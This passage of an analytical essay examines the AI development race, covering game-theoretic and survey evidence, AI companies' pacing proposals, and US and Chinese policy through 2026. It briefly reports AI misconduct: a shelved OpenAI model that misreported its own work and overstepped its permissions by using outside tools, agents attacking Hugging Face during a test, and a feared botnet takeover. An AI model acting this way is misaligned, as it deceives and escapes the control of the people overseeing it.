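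One possible explanation is that, if players must always be safe or always unsafe, mutual safety and mutual recklessness are both stable at 60 percent and at 90 percent. A participant who expected an unsafe rival therefore had reason to be unsafe at either level of risk. At 10 percent, unsafe development has a higher payoff whatever the rival does. But participants could also copy their rival's last move. When the researchers included strategies of that kind, starting safe and then copying was the only equilibrium at 90 percent. By that calculation, people should have become more careful when the risk rose from 60 to 90 percent, but they did not.

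The fall from 64 to 56 percent is also less reliable than it looks. The effect is small to moderate, at about a third of a standard deviation. The researchers added and recruited the 10 percent group only after seeing the earlier results. South Africans made up 69 percent of that group but only 23 percent of the group with a 60 percent risk. When the researchers adjusted for nationality and other differences, they could no longer distinguish the effect of the stated risk from zero.

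The rival's most recent choice mattered more. In one version of the analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were more than twice as high if the rival had chosen unsafe development in the previous round. The researchers caution that this association may not be causal, because each player's choices depend on everything both players have done so far.

The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the title implies. When both players had just chosen safe development, those who were further behind were more likely to switch to unsafe development, but this effect was statistically significant only in the version of the analysis that accounted for first-round choices. Among players who had just chosen unsafe development against a safe rival, the estimated effect of being further behind was slightly in the opposite direction.

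The experiment's most important limitation for the argument about AI is that a setback in the game hurts only the winner. It therefore tests whether people discount the prize, but cannot test whether they would hold back to avoid a disaster that also strikes the loser. The sums were also tiny, and the participants were members of the public with no experience of running a laboratory or a government.

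A much smaller experiment, described in the forum post *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, varied the crisis people had in mind. Forty-two members of a LessWrong Telegram group forecast how likely the United States and China were to cooperate on AI over the next 100 years. Before answering, about half of them imagined being the US president. In this scenario, China's AI had begun to improve itself rapidly, China would give it control of its military within weeks, and the president's advisers unanimously recommended an immediate strike.

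People who read this story gave higher estimates for every kind of cooperation. The estimate for a mutual pause in AI development rose from 13 to 19 percent, and for mutual inspections of laboratories and data centres from 23 to 28 percent. Yet 38 percent of these readers also authorised the strike. That is only about eight people, from a group with an unusual interest in AI risk, so the percentages could easily differ in a larger sample. The combination is still plausible because, as in the models of sabotage, fear of a rival's AI can be a reason both to sign a treaty and to attack. The estimates also measured what respondents expected governments to do, which can differ from what the respondents would do themselves.

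### What AI researchers expect

Surveys of AI researchers usually ask how likely a catastrophe is. Roussel and colleagues justified their assumed risk of 15 percent with a 2023 survey of more than 2,700 researchers. AI has changed so much since then that the survey is better read as a record of what researchers thought at the time.

Depending on the question's wording, 38 to 51 percent of researchers in the survey saw at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues also cite earlier surveys that put the combined risk of "bad or extremely bad outcomes" at 31 percent. That figure is not an estimate of p, because bad outcomes can include ones far less severe than extinction.

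The researchers in the 2023 survey also disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. An estimate of the risk is not enough to answer that question. In the LessWrong post's game, for example, the best choice also depends on how bad a catastrophe would be and on whether the rival is building anyway. To learn whether researchers discount the value of winning, a survey would also have to ask what they think the rival will do and how bad they think losing the race would be.

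### What the public wants

The same gap appears in opinion polls. Roussel and colleagues report that 64 percent of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe and controllable. The figure comes from polling by the Future of Life Institute, the advocacy group behind the October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, and a Reuters/Ipsos poll supported it. As Roussel and colleagues describe it, the proposition doesn't mention a rival. People who agree with it are comparing a world with an unsafe system to a world without one, and the discount is largest in that comparison.

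Other polls ask about competition with a rival but not about the risk. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey in which 43 percent of Americans called it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI. Americans were also three times as likely to say that China is more advanced as to say that the United States is, though many were not sure. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports stronger support for staying ahead.

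These results do not contradict each other, because a person can want both safety and the lead. Polls that make people choose between the two are more useful. Change Research, a polling company, questioned 2,702 registered voters in April 2026. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority preferred stricter regulation even when warned that the United States might lose its lead to China, an argument that President Trump and other opponents of regulation have used.

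A poll from March 2026 had a similar result. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports that more Americans supported guardrails on AI than thought it important for the country to lead China in technology. The Human Artistry Campaign commissioned the poll and had an interest in the result, because it represents actors, musicians, writers and others whose work AI threatens. Comparing support for two separate statements is also weaker evidence than asking people to choose between them.

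Even the Change Research question doesn't closely match the choice in the models. Voters may want stricter rules because they worry about jobs, fraud or children, which have little to do with losing control of a superintelligence. Losing the lead in AI also sounds much milder than living under a rival's permanent military dominance. The poll does show that many voters would give up some advantage for some protection, but how much they would give up, and at what level of risk, is still unknown.

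People may not see the trade-off unless someone points it out. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, describes an American survey experiment published in January 2019. Every respondent read that the United States and China were investing billions of dollars in AI for weapons, surveillance and cyber operations. Some also read one of three short news articles, one of which was nationalist in tone. GovAI concluded that communicating the dangers of an arms race requires explaining the trade-offs between policies.

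Many people choose a middle course when pollsters offer one. In 2024 the AI Policy Institute, an American group that commissions polls on AI, surveyed 1,040 people. Its director, Daniel Colson, told TIME that people overwhelmingly wanted AI development with guardrails. He said the public did not see stopping development as an option but also thought it risky to give companies free rein. A cautious public can still want to keep its rivals behind. In the same survey, 63 percent wanted to make it illegal to export powerful AI models to potential adversaries such as China, and 14 percent disagreed.

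Roussel and colleagues argue that the public increasingly sees uncontrolled AI as costly, which would leave more room for a moratorium. Besides the 64 percent figure, they cite 2023 polls in which 43 percent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction and about 60 percent supported a six-month pause. These polls asked different questions, so they can't establish that concern is rising.

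Shared awareness would also require concern in China. In April 2024, Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking, the country's two most prestigious universities. Eighty percent agreed that AI would do more good than harm, and 7.5 percent took the opposite view. These answers don't show what the students would think of a race, because a person can expect AI to do more good than harm and also see a 10 percent chance of disaster.

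## How AI companies have acted on the risks they describe

The heads of several leading AI companies have warned that AI might cause a catastrophe, and have kept building it. In October 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for human civilisation at 10 to 25 percent. Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer SpaceXAI, said in March 2024 that the chance of AI ending humanity was about 10 or 20 percent. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, dislikes such estimates but said in July 2025 that the risk was "definitely non-zero and it's probably non-negligible". Sam Altman of OpenAI has called it "not zero".

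Suppose again that winning is worth 100 and a catastrophe is a loss of 900. At a risk of 10 percent, building without a rival has an expected value of zero, and a company with a rival would pause only if it were certain that the rival would pause too. At 25 percent, building without a rival is worth −150, and a one-in-three chance that the rival would pause is enough for the company to pause. Amodei's range therefore covers both a company that would almost never pause and one that would pause on fairly weak assurances. His figure also combines loss of control with misuse of AI and conflict over it, so it is not an estimate of p.

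### The reasons for building anyway

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He thinks good choices could make the risk very small. He objects to treating it as a fixed number, and says people who ask whether AI is worth the risk often imagine rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" instead of considering how developers can change the odds.

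Amodei gives three reasons for not stopping: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed the last of these. The benefits matter to him personally. In an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

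Anthropic's strategy also depends on influencing its competitors, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". He asks recruits who join because of one of Anthropic's safety practices to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few such messages, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. He denies that the strategy means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, which is the reasoning behind Tan's saviour premium. But he concedes that the strategy works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

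The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Anthropic's strategy is a bad bargain because it draws rivals into a race to superintelligence along with the race to better practices, and he considers even the best current practices woefully inadequate. Amodei also admits that the strategy works to some extent from second place, which makes it a weaker reason to be first.

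The fear of authoritarian states is a separate argument about L, the value of losing, and it would apply even if Chinese developers were as careful as American ones.

### What a discount would look like

A company that places less value on winning the race because of misalignment risk should be willing to give something up for safety. It might hold back a finished model, put off training the next one, offer to slow down if its rivals do, or let outsiders check its work.

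Some of these steps are better evidence than others. A company that holds back a model loses revenue, but it can still use the model internally to help build its successor. A company that puts off a training run loses part of its lead. A company that offers to slow down together with its rivals gives up nothing until they accept. A company in a prisoner's dilemma would make that offer as readily as one in a coordination game, because in both games each side prefers mutual restraint to a mutual race.

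### The model that OpenAI shelved

In September 2026 OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Zeff (2026), in the Wall Street Journal report *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, writes that the model was worse than its predecessor at being honest with users about what it had done and at staying within its permissions. It would continue a task without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. OpenAI gave up a model that was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the company confirmed the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

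OpenAI made this decision alone and asked nothing of its rivals in return. It gave up the model's revenue, but that may have been small. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and two more models, Sol and Luna, the week before. It released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI also did not plan to slow its research. Zeff reports that it intended to work on the safety of future models, which it expected to be even more capable.

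The decision also has an ordinary commercial explanation. A product that misreports its own work and oversteps its permissions will annoy customers and may lead to lawsuits. In the model by Choi and colleagues, liability alone can make a firm hold back a product it thinks is unsafe, even though the firm faces no danger of losing control of anything. OpenAI's decision is good evidence that the company will give up some revenue when a test goes badly, but weaker evidence that it acted out of fear of a shared catastrophe.

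### Offers to slow down together

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). It also disclosed that its AI, Claude, now wrote more than 80 percent of the company's code. Anthropic wanted a pause only if "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" stopped on the same terms, Fortune (2026) reports. OpenAI had taken a different position the day before, saying in a report quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately determine the rules.

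In July, employees went further towards a common position. "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter about automated AI research, had 1,134 signatories on its first day, all from companies building frontier models. They included Amodei, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The signatories asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one ever became necessary, Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. OpenAI's statement, reproduced by Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, placed the need to slow down "at some point in the future".

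Signing the letter required little of its signatories, since they could continue the same work afterward. But people at rival companies signed it together and in public, so it may have given the companies some common knowledge of each other's concern. The letter did not specify what any company would do if the others slowed down.

By September Amodei wanted to slow down immediately. AI had begun to speed up AI research across the industry, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. Now he expected an extra year or two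 of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei's plan had three steps. The first, which Anthropic committed to unilaterally, was to give outside evaluators from organisations such as METR roughly the access that employees have. The second was for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. He noted that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. The third was to try to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

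*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Musk, Altman and Hassabis all endorsed the essay within nine hours. Musk's support was the most surprising because he had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. None of the three promised to slow down alone, but Altman said in an interview released the same day that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year because it had too much safety work to do. Delaying a share sale can be costly, but companies do it for many reasons.

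### What Anthropic did alone

David Sacks, a former Trump official and a critic of the plan, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. Amodei partly answered him in a November essay, disclosing that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first large stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The company mainly wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from theft. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

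Anthropic also promised to try out a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it in research to improve the capabilities of later models. Amodei wants a law that would set the wait at perhaps 60 to 90 days for every frontier company.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The table gives median estimates of how long each measure would delay dangerous AI, from *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) by Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project.

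| Measure | Status | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Anthropic has done this | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day waiting period throughout the takeoff | Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait as an experiment | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, about 4 weeks for automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 60-to-90-day waiting period from January 2027 | Amodei proposes a wait of this length as law | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months respectively |

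The first estimate is so small because Anthropic's researchers kept working during the six weeks. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. All the figures come from a single forecasting model with wide uncertainty, and the last row is also based on the generous assumption that the wait would apply to every small improvement in a model.

Amodei is measuring what Anthropic gives up, while Lifland is measuring how long the danger is postponed. Six weeks can be a large part of a company's commercial lead and still barely postpone the danger. Anthropic's own loss is the more relevant measure of whether it discounts the value of winning, but Amodei doesn't put a figure on it. He says only that Anthropic has often given up revenue or substantial parts of its lead to stay true to its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it loses out in the near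 term, but adds that at other times it doesn't.

Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The company had released its latest model, Claude Fable 5.2, three weeks earlier, so it had a new product to sell when the pause began.

### Limits without an agreed measure

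On the day Amodei's second essay appeared, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that the leading companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The proposal depended on other companies joining, and OpenAI gave up nothing by making it.

They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, with Anthropic's own figures and an offer to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and that companies could easily game it. He also expected the limits to push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. This can make a model much better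 at its work without improving its predictions of text, so a company could stay under the limit and still pull ahead. Without an agreed measure, the companies lack the shared limit that lets firms pace in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

### Regulatory capture and other explanations

Sacks said that if the companies didn't slow down voluntarily, it would prove that Amodei's proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture". Regulatory capture happens when companies shape the rules of their own industry to suit themselves. Amodei gave the charge some support in September, when he wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Limiting every company's pace would help the leading company stay ahead, and a rich company can afford audits and risk assessments that a small one cannot.

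The timing of Anthropic's warnings has also made people suspicious. The company called for a pause in June, days after it had filed confidentially to go public and soon after investors had valued it at close to $1 trillion. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that sceptics read such announcements as business strategy. *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), from Fudan University in China, also notes the timing. Rivals are unlikely to be convinced by a warning that might also raise the company's share price.

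Anthropic's lobbying is mixed evidence about whether it wants only to protect itself. A bill it drafted, which leaked in October, would have overridden so many state laws that Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought passing it was not clearly better than passing nothing. In his November essay, however, Amodei argued that federal law should mainly set a minimum and that states should be free to go further in most areas. He also opposed any weakening of companies' liability for the harm they cause. A company that wanted only to protect itself would be unlikely to ask for more regulators and continued lawsuits. But Amodei wrote the essay after critics had attacked the draft, and he may have been responding to them.

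Fear of legislation could explain some of the companies' restraint, even if they weren't worried about losing control of AI. Eight days before Amodei's September essay, the New York State Assembly (2026) published a letter from the lawmakers behind what they called the three strongest state laws on frontier AI. The lawmakers urged the companies to work together to remove the risk of a catastrophe from their rush to build. Senator Bernie Sanders was campaigning to make the most advanced AI illegal. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others, which would mean that executives endorsed a mild slowdown to prevent stricter limits.

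The remaining explanation is that the executives are sincerely afraid and don't trust their rivals. Amodei says democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because Chinese projects would overtake them if they slowed further. He trusts his American competitors more, but still wants evaluators inside every company to verify what it does.

An executive may have all these motives at once, fearing a catastrophe, preferring rules that suit the company, and wanting to stay out of court. Investors add pressure too. Anthropic's shares had been trading for less than two weeks when Amodei published his second essay. The largest cloud companies, which supply much of the computing power for AI, were borrowing too much to be planning for a long pause. Reuters reported in November 2026 that they were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year.

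### Which model the conduct fits

In 2026 the companies took small steps alone, made large offers that depended on others, and kept racing. This looks most like the middle range in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms would prefer that they all slow down, but each keeps racing while the others do. Firms in the model also develop at full speed until they reach the limit of what safety methods can handle, and only then have a reason to slow down. Amodei's change of mind between 2023 and 2026 follows the same pattern.

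The small steps fit *Racing to the Precipice* better, because the leader in that model gives up part of its lead for safety. Amodei's limit on slowing down relative to China matches a formula in the paper, which sets the leader's safety level at its lead divided by its enmity. The leader therefore gives up exactly its lead when enmity is 1. At that level, the follower thinks defeat is as bad as disaster and will drop every precaution to win. If Chinese developers also feared a catastrophe more than losing, an American leader could slow down by more than its lead without losing the race. Amodei's limit therefore depends on his assumption that his rivals would not slow down at all.

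Tan's model fits the companies' behavior less well. Its states deploy as soon as leading becomes better than following, but OpenAI and Anthropic have both held back AI models they could have released. None of those AI models would have given its owner a decisive advantage, though, so the race Tan describes may not have started yet.

Amodei has promised that Anthropic would stop if it came to think safe AI was impossible. This promise is hard to fit into any model where only the winner's system matters, because stopping alone would not prevent the catastrophe if rivals were still racing. It makes more sense if Anthropic's own project adds to the danger, or if Amodei would refuse to take part whatever the result. Nobody can check whether he would keep the promise, because he still believes safe AI is possible.

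Companies' behavior so far is hard to interpret because none has yet had a rival that stopped. A company in a prisoner's dilemma and one in a coordination game would both call for an agreement and keep racing until it took effect, but the first would then break it and the second would honor it. A company that did not believe in the danger might make the same speeches to please voters and regulators. Embedded evaluators could eventually tell these companies apart, but only if most of the leading developers slowed down and the evaluators could see what the rest did next.

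## How the United States and China have treated the risk

Amodei's plan for pacing requires governments to permit and enforce limits at home and negotiate them abroad. The United States and China matter most because nearly all the leading developers are in those two countries. Either government might keep racing because it does not believe that people could lose control of AI, or because it believes they could but fears defeat more. Or it might talk about the danger mainly for advantage, for example to persuade its rival to slow down. A government could make the same speeches in all three cases, so its actions are better evidence of its motives.

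### American policy

In July 2025 the White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, which said that the United States was in a race for global dominance in AI and had to win it, as it had won the space race.

One short passage of the plan deals with control. Officials acknowledged that developers often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer. They recommended research on how models work inside and how to control them, because unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. This is a kind of discount, since an unreliable system is worth less to its owner, but it leaves out the shared catastrophe, which makes up most of the discount when D is much larger than W.

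President Trump's statements about AI risk changed a good deal in the autumn of 2026. On 14 September, soon after Amodei and other company heads urged a slowdown, he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). By early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026). The next day he said that he and Xi Jinping "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails" (jacquesthibs, *Trump on superintelligence*, 2026).

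The September remark is what one would expect from a leader who doesn't believe the risk is real. The November remarks could come from a leader who believes it is real but fears losing the race more, since Trump was willing to accept some safety measures if they reduced the lead only slightly. He could equally have been thinking of hackers and fraud. He has not said how much of the lead he would give up for safety, or which dangers he would give it up to prevent.

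The administration has sometimes been stricter in practice than in its public statements. An executive order in June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and said it did not require licensing. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the result as de facto licensing.

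The US government took a leading company's best products off the market for almost three weeks, which suggests it cares about more than speed. But export controls are meant to keep technology away from foreigners, so using them suggests officials feared misuse or theft more than AI escaping. A check before release can also come too late. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, which a rule about releases would not cover. Outsiders cannot see what officials look for, because the administration was still refusing to release information about its AI testing framework in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

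In October Trump announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*). "Super intelligence", or SI, is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so the name does not necessarily mean the task force will focus on superhuman AI. Putting an intelligence chief in charge would fit either a government that mainly wants to watch its rivals or one that wants to know whether those rivals are losing control of their AI.

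Rendall and colleagues think the administration has shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would be aligned. They cite, among other evidence, a drive in early 2025 to dismiss recently hired federal employees, which hit most of those working on AI, including on its safety. The interventions of June 2026 make that judgement look a little harsh but don't overturn it, since none is clearly about alignment.

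### Chinese policy

Xi has been more consistent. In a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, he said that people should always guide AI "with human wisdom and international consensus" (Chen and Gu, 2026, *China advances global AI governance on all fronts*). According to the Chinese account described in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), he told Trump at the White House in September that the two countries could jointly prevent misuse of AI and keep it "always under human control". He repeated the point in Shenzhen in November.

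The phrase could refer to a misaligned superintelligence, but in a one-party state it could also refer to the Party's control over what people do with AI. Chinese officials have been worried about the latter. In September, after a week of warnings from Silicon Valley about the end of humanity, China rebuffed what it saw as "fearmongering". *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), an opinion piece by Catherine Thorbecke in The Straits Times, argues that Beijing's more immediate fear is that people will use AI to tear society apart.

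A much plainer statement of the danger appeared on 16 November in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an essay on the practical challenges of governing AI globally, Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) warns that frontier models already show signs of slipping out of human constraints. Qing Yuan writes that during an intelligence explosion, AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect and might threaten human survival. The essay adds that AI risks cross borders quickly and that no country can manage them alone. The catastrophe it describes would harm both the winner and the loser of an AI race.

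The warning takes up a small part of a long essay and comes at the end of a list of dangers that includes deepfakes of politicians, automated attacks on city water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Qing Yuan wants governments to set safety limits that nobody may cross, while leaving industry room to experiment, and never proposes slowing down. Qing Yuan also wants cooperation to begin with "low-sensitivity" subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, so that countries can build trust before taking on harder ones. That is a sensible way to approach a rival, but it leaves superintelligence until last, and AI companies may build it before then.

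Specialists disagree about how much the essay reveals. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, calls it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. jacquesthibs reports Sheehan's view but notes that others may read the essay as the journal's opinion rather than a change in policy. The meaning of the key term is also uncertain, because some Chinese readers understand the words for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as "intelligence burst".

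China has begun to write rules, which would be better evidence than essays of how it treats the risk. In September it published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. The framework explicitly names loss of control, according to Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of the group AI Safety Connect, in an interview published by Zhang (张, 2026), *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？* ("If AI has a 20% chance of destroying humanity, what should we do?"). ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026) reports that on 3 November China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems.

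Standards for the whole life cycle could cover training and internal use, which an American check before release would miss. But a law could also focus on content, data and fraud. Until the details are public, it is unclear whether the rules would stop a Chinese company from training a system it might not be able to control.

China also gives up less than the United States by talking about limits, because it is behind and an international limit would constrain the leader first. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the laggard has the most to gain from racing while the frontrunner pauses. An American official who knows this could believe every word of the *Qiushi* essay and still suspect that China wants restraint mainly from the United States.

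### What the two governments have agreed

In November 2024 Presidents Xi and Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In 2026 Xi and Trump discussed AI at three summits.

| Summit | Result for AI | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | A place for AI in the two countries' strategic dialogue | What the dialogue would cover |
| Washington, September | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for communicating about AI incidents | Which incidents count, and what each side would tell the other |
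| Shenzhen, November | Agreement that humans should be involved in military decisions made with AI; Trump also spoke of "joint guardrails" | How either would work |

The Beijing summit produced modest results after months of high expectations. Analysts at Fudan University (2026) thought it had helped bring AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for talks, while DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* calls the promise of the new channels uncertain. By September, worries about a catastrophe had put AI at the top of the leaders' agenda, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026).

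The most useful result so far may be the incident channel, which Berkowitz (2026) describes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise wanted a back channel to Beijing in place before any crisis. If an escaped AI attacked a government's systems, that government could use the channel to ask its rival what had happened before retaliating. This could make an accidental war less likely, but it gives neither country a reason to be less eager to build the most powerful system first.

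The agreement on military decisions is similarly limited because, as in the nuclear winter debate, it restrains the use of a weapon but not its development. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it meant that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and that competition between the two countries would not affect it, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He is probably right about competition, because both countries can keep this promise and continue racing. The agreement also depends on people still being able to give the orders. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how it will work in practice.

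The two governments have described the Shenzhen meeting differently. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reports in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, ed., 2026) that Xi asked for closer coordination to guard against the security risks of AI, and that Trump asked for more cooperation on "farm products, energy and super intelligence". The report does not mention the promise about military decisions or any joint guardrails. A shared text would have given each government more reason to believe that the other had committed itself.

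None of these accounts includes an offer by either government to slow AI development if the other does. Miailhe argues that the two countries should first agree on limits for loss of control and malicious use, starting with ways to detect and respond to incidents. He thinks a slowdown would have to be mutual, since others have little reason to hold back if one side refuses any constraint. The two leaders were still some way from such an agreement in November, when Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

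It is harder to say whether each government knows that the other is worried. Chinese readers have seen reports of American alarm. On 10 September a state news site carried a Global Times report that three Anthropic researchers feared AI could destroy humanity within the decade. Cowhig (2026) translated the report in *2026*, a post on the two countries' press coverage. On 14 September the American president called such fears a hoax. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media had also claimed Washington wanted to talk about AI because it was afraid of losing the race.

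In China, the *Qiushi* essay and the complaint about fearmongering came only two months apart. From such mixed statements, each government can tell that some influential people on the other side are frightened, but not whether their fear would determine policy. In the earlier example from the LessWrong post's game, a government that put the risk at 20 percent would pause only if it was at least 44 percent confident that its rival would too. The statements give either government little reason to be that confident.

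### Chips and copied models

A new American rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. It requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese developers had been renting chips abroad that they could not import. One of them, Moonshot, expects that losing this access completely would double the time between its major releases, to a year or more, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

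Bessent defends the American lead as the best protection against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers use in cyberattacks. People who fear losing control of AI also have a reason to want a lead. Rendall and colleagues quote Aschenbrenner's 2024 argument that a healthy lead would let the United States "cash in" part of it for extra work on alignment. They object that he assumed Washington would want to use the lead that way, and that China would not go to war before the United States reached superintelligence.

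The chip controls would be better evidence of a discount if the US government made its own companies use the extra time for safety, but so far it has left that to them. A government would slow only its rival if it thought the danger came from China, or if it did not believe in the danger and just wanted to win.

Qing Yuan blames "certain countries" that impose export controls for a loss of trust between the great powers, which makes it hard to work together on military AI or joint risk assessments. Chinese commentators expect further restrictions to speed up China's efforts to become self-sufficient. Bessent has seen some sign of this, since Chinese companies have ordered few of the H200 chips that Nvidia may still sell them with a licence, but he believes China's own chips are many years behind.

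China is building controls too. In October it proposed restricting exports of 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse.

The other dispute is about distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. On 8 September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). Chinese officials had reportedly defended the practice as a standard technique in talks between the two governments in July. According to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an American official said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers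 called it one factor among several.

This disagreement affects the case for a pause more than either government has acknowledged. If the American official is right, a slowdown in the United States would also slow Chinese companies, because they would have fewer new models to learn from. The objection that a pause hands China the lead would then be much weaker. If the other two sources are right, Chinese companies could overtake the United States during a pause largely by their own efforts, so the objection would hold. Either way, a lead that a rival can partly copy within months is worth less than it appears, which lowers W for whoever is ahead.

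### Whether only Washington promotes the race

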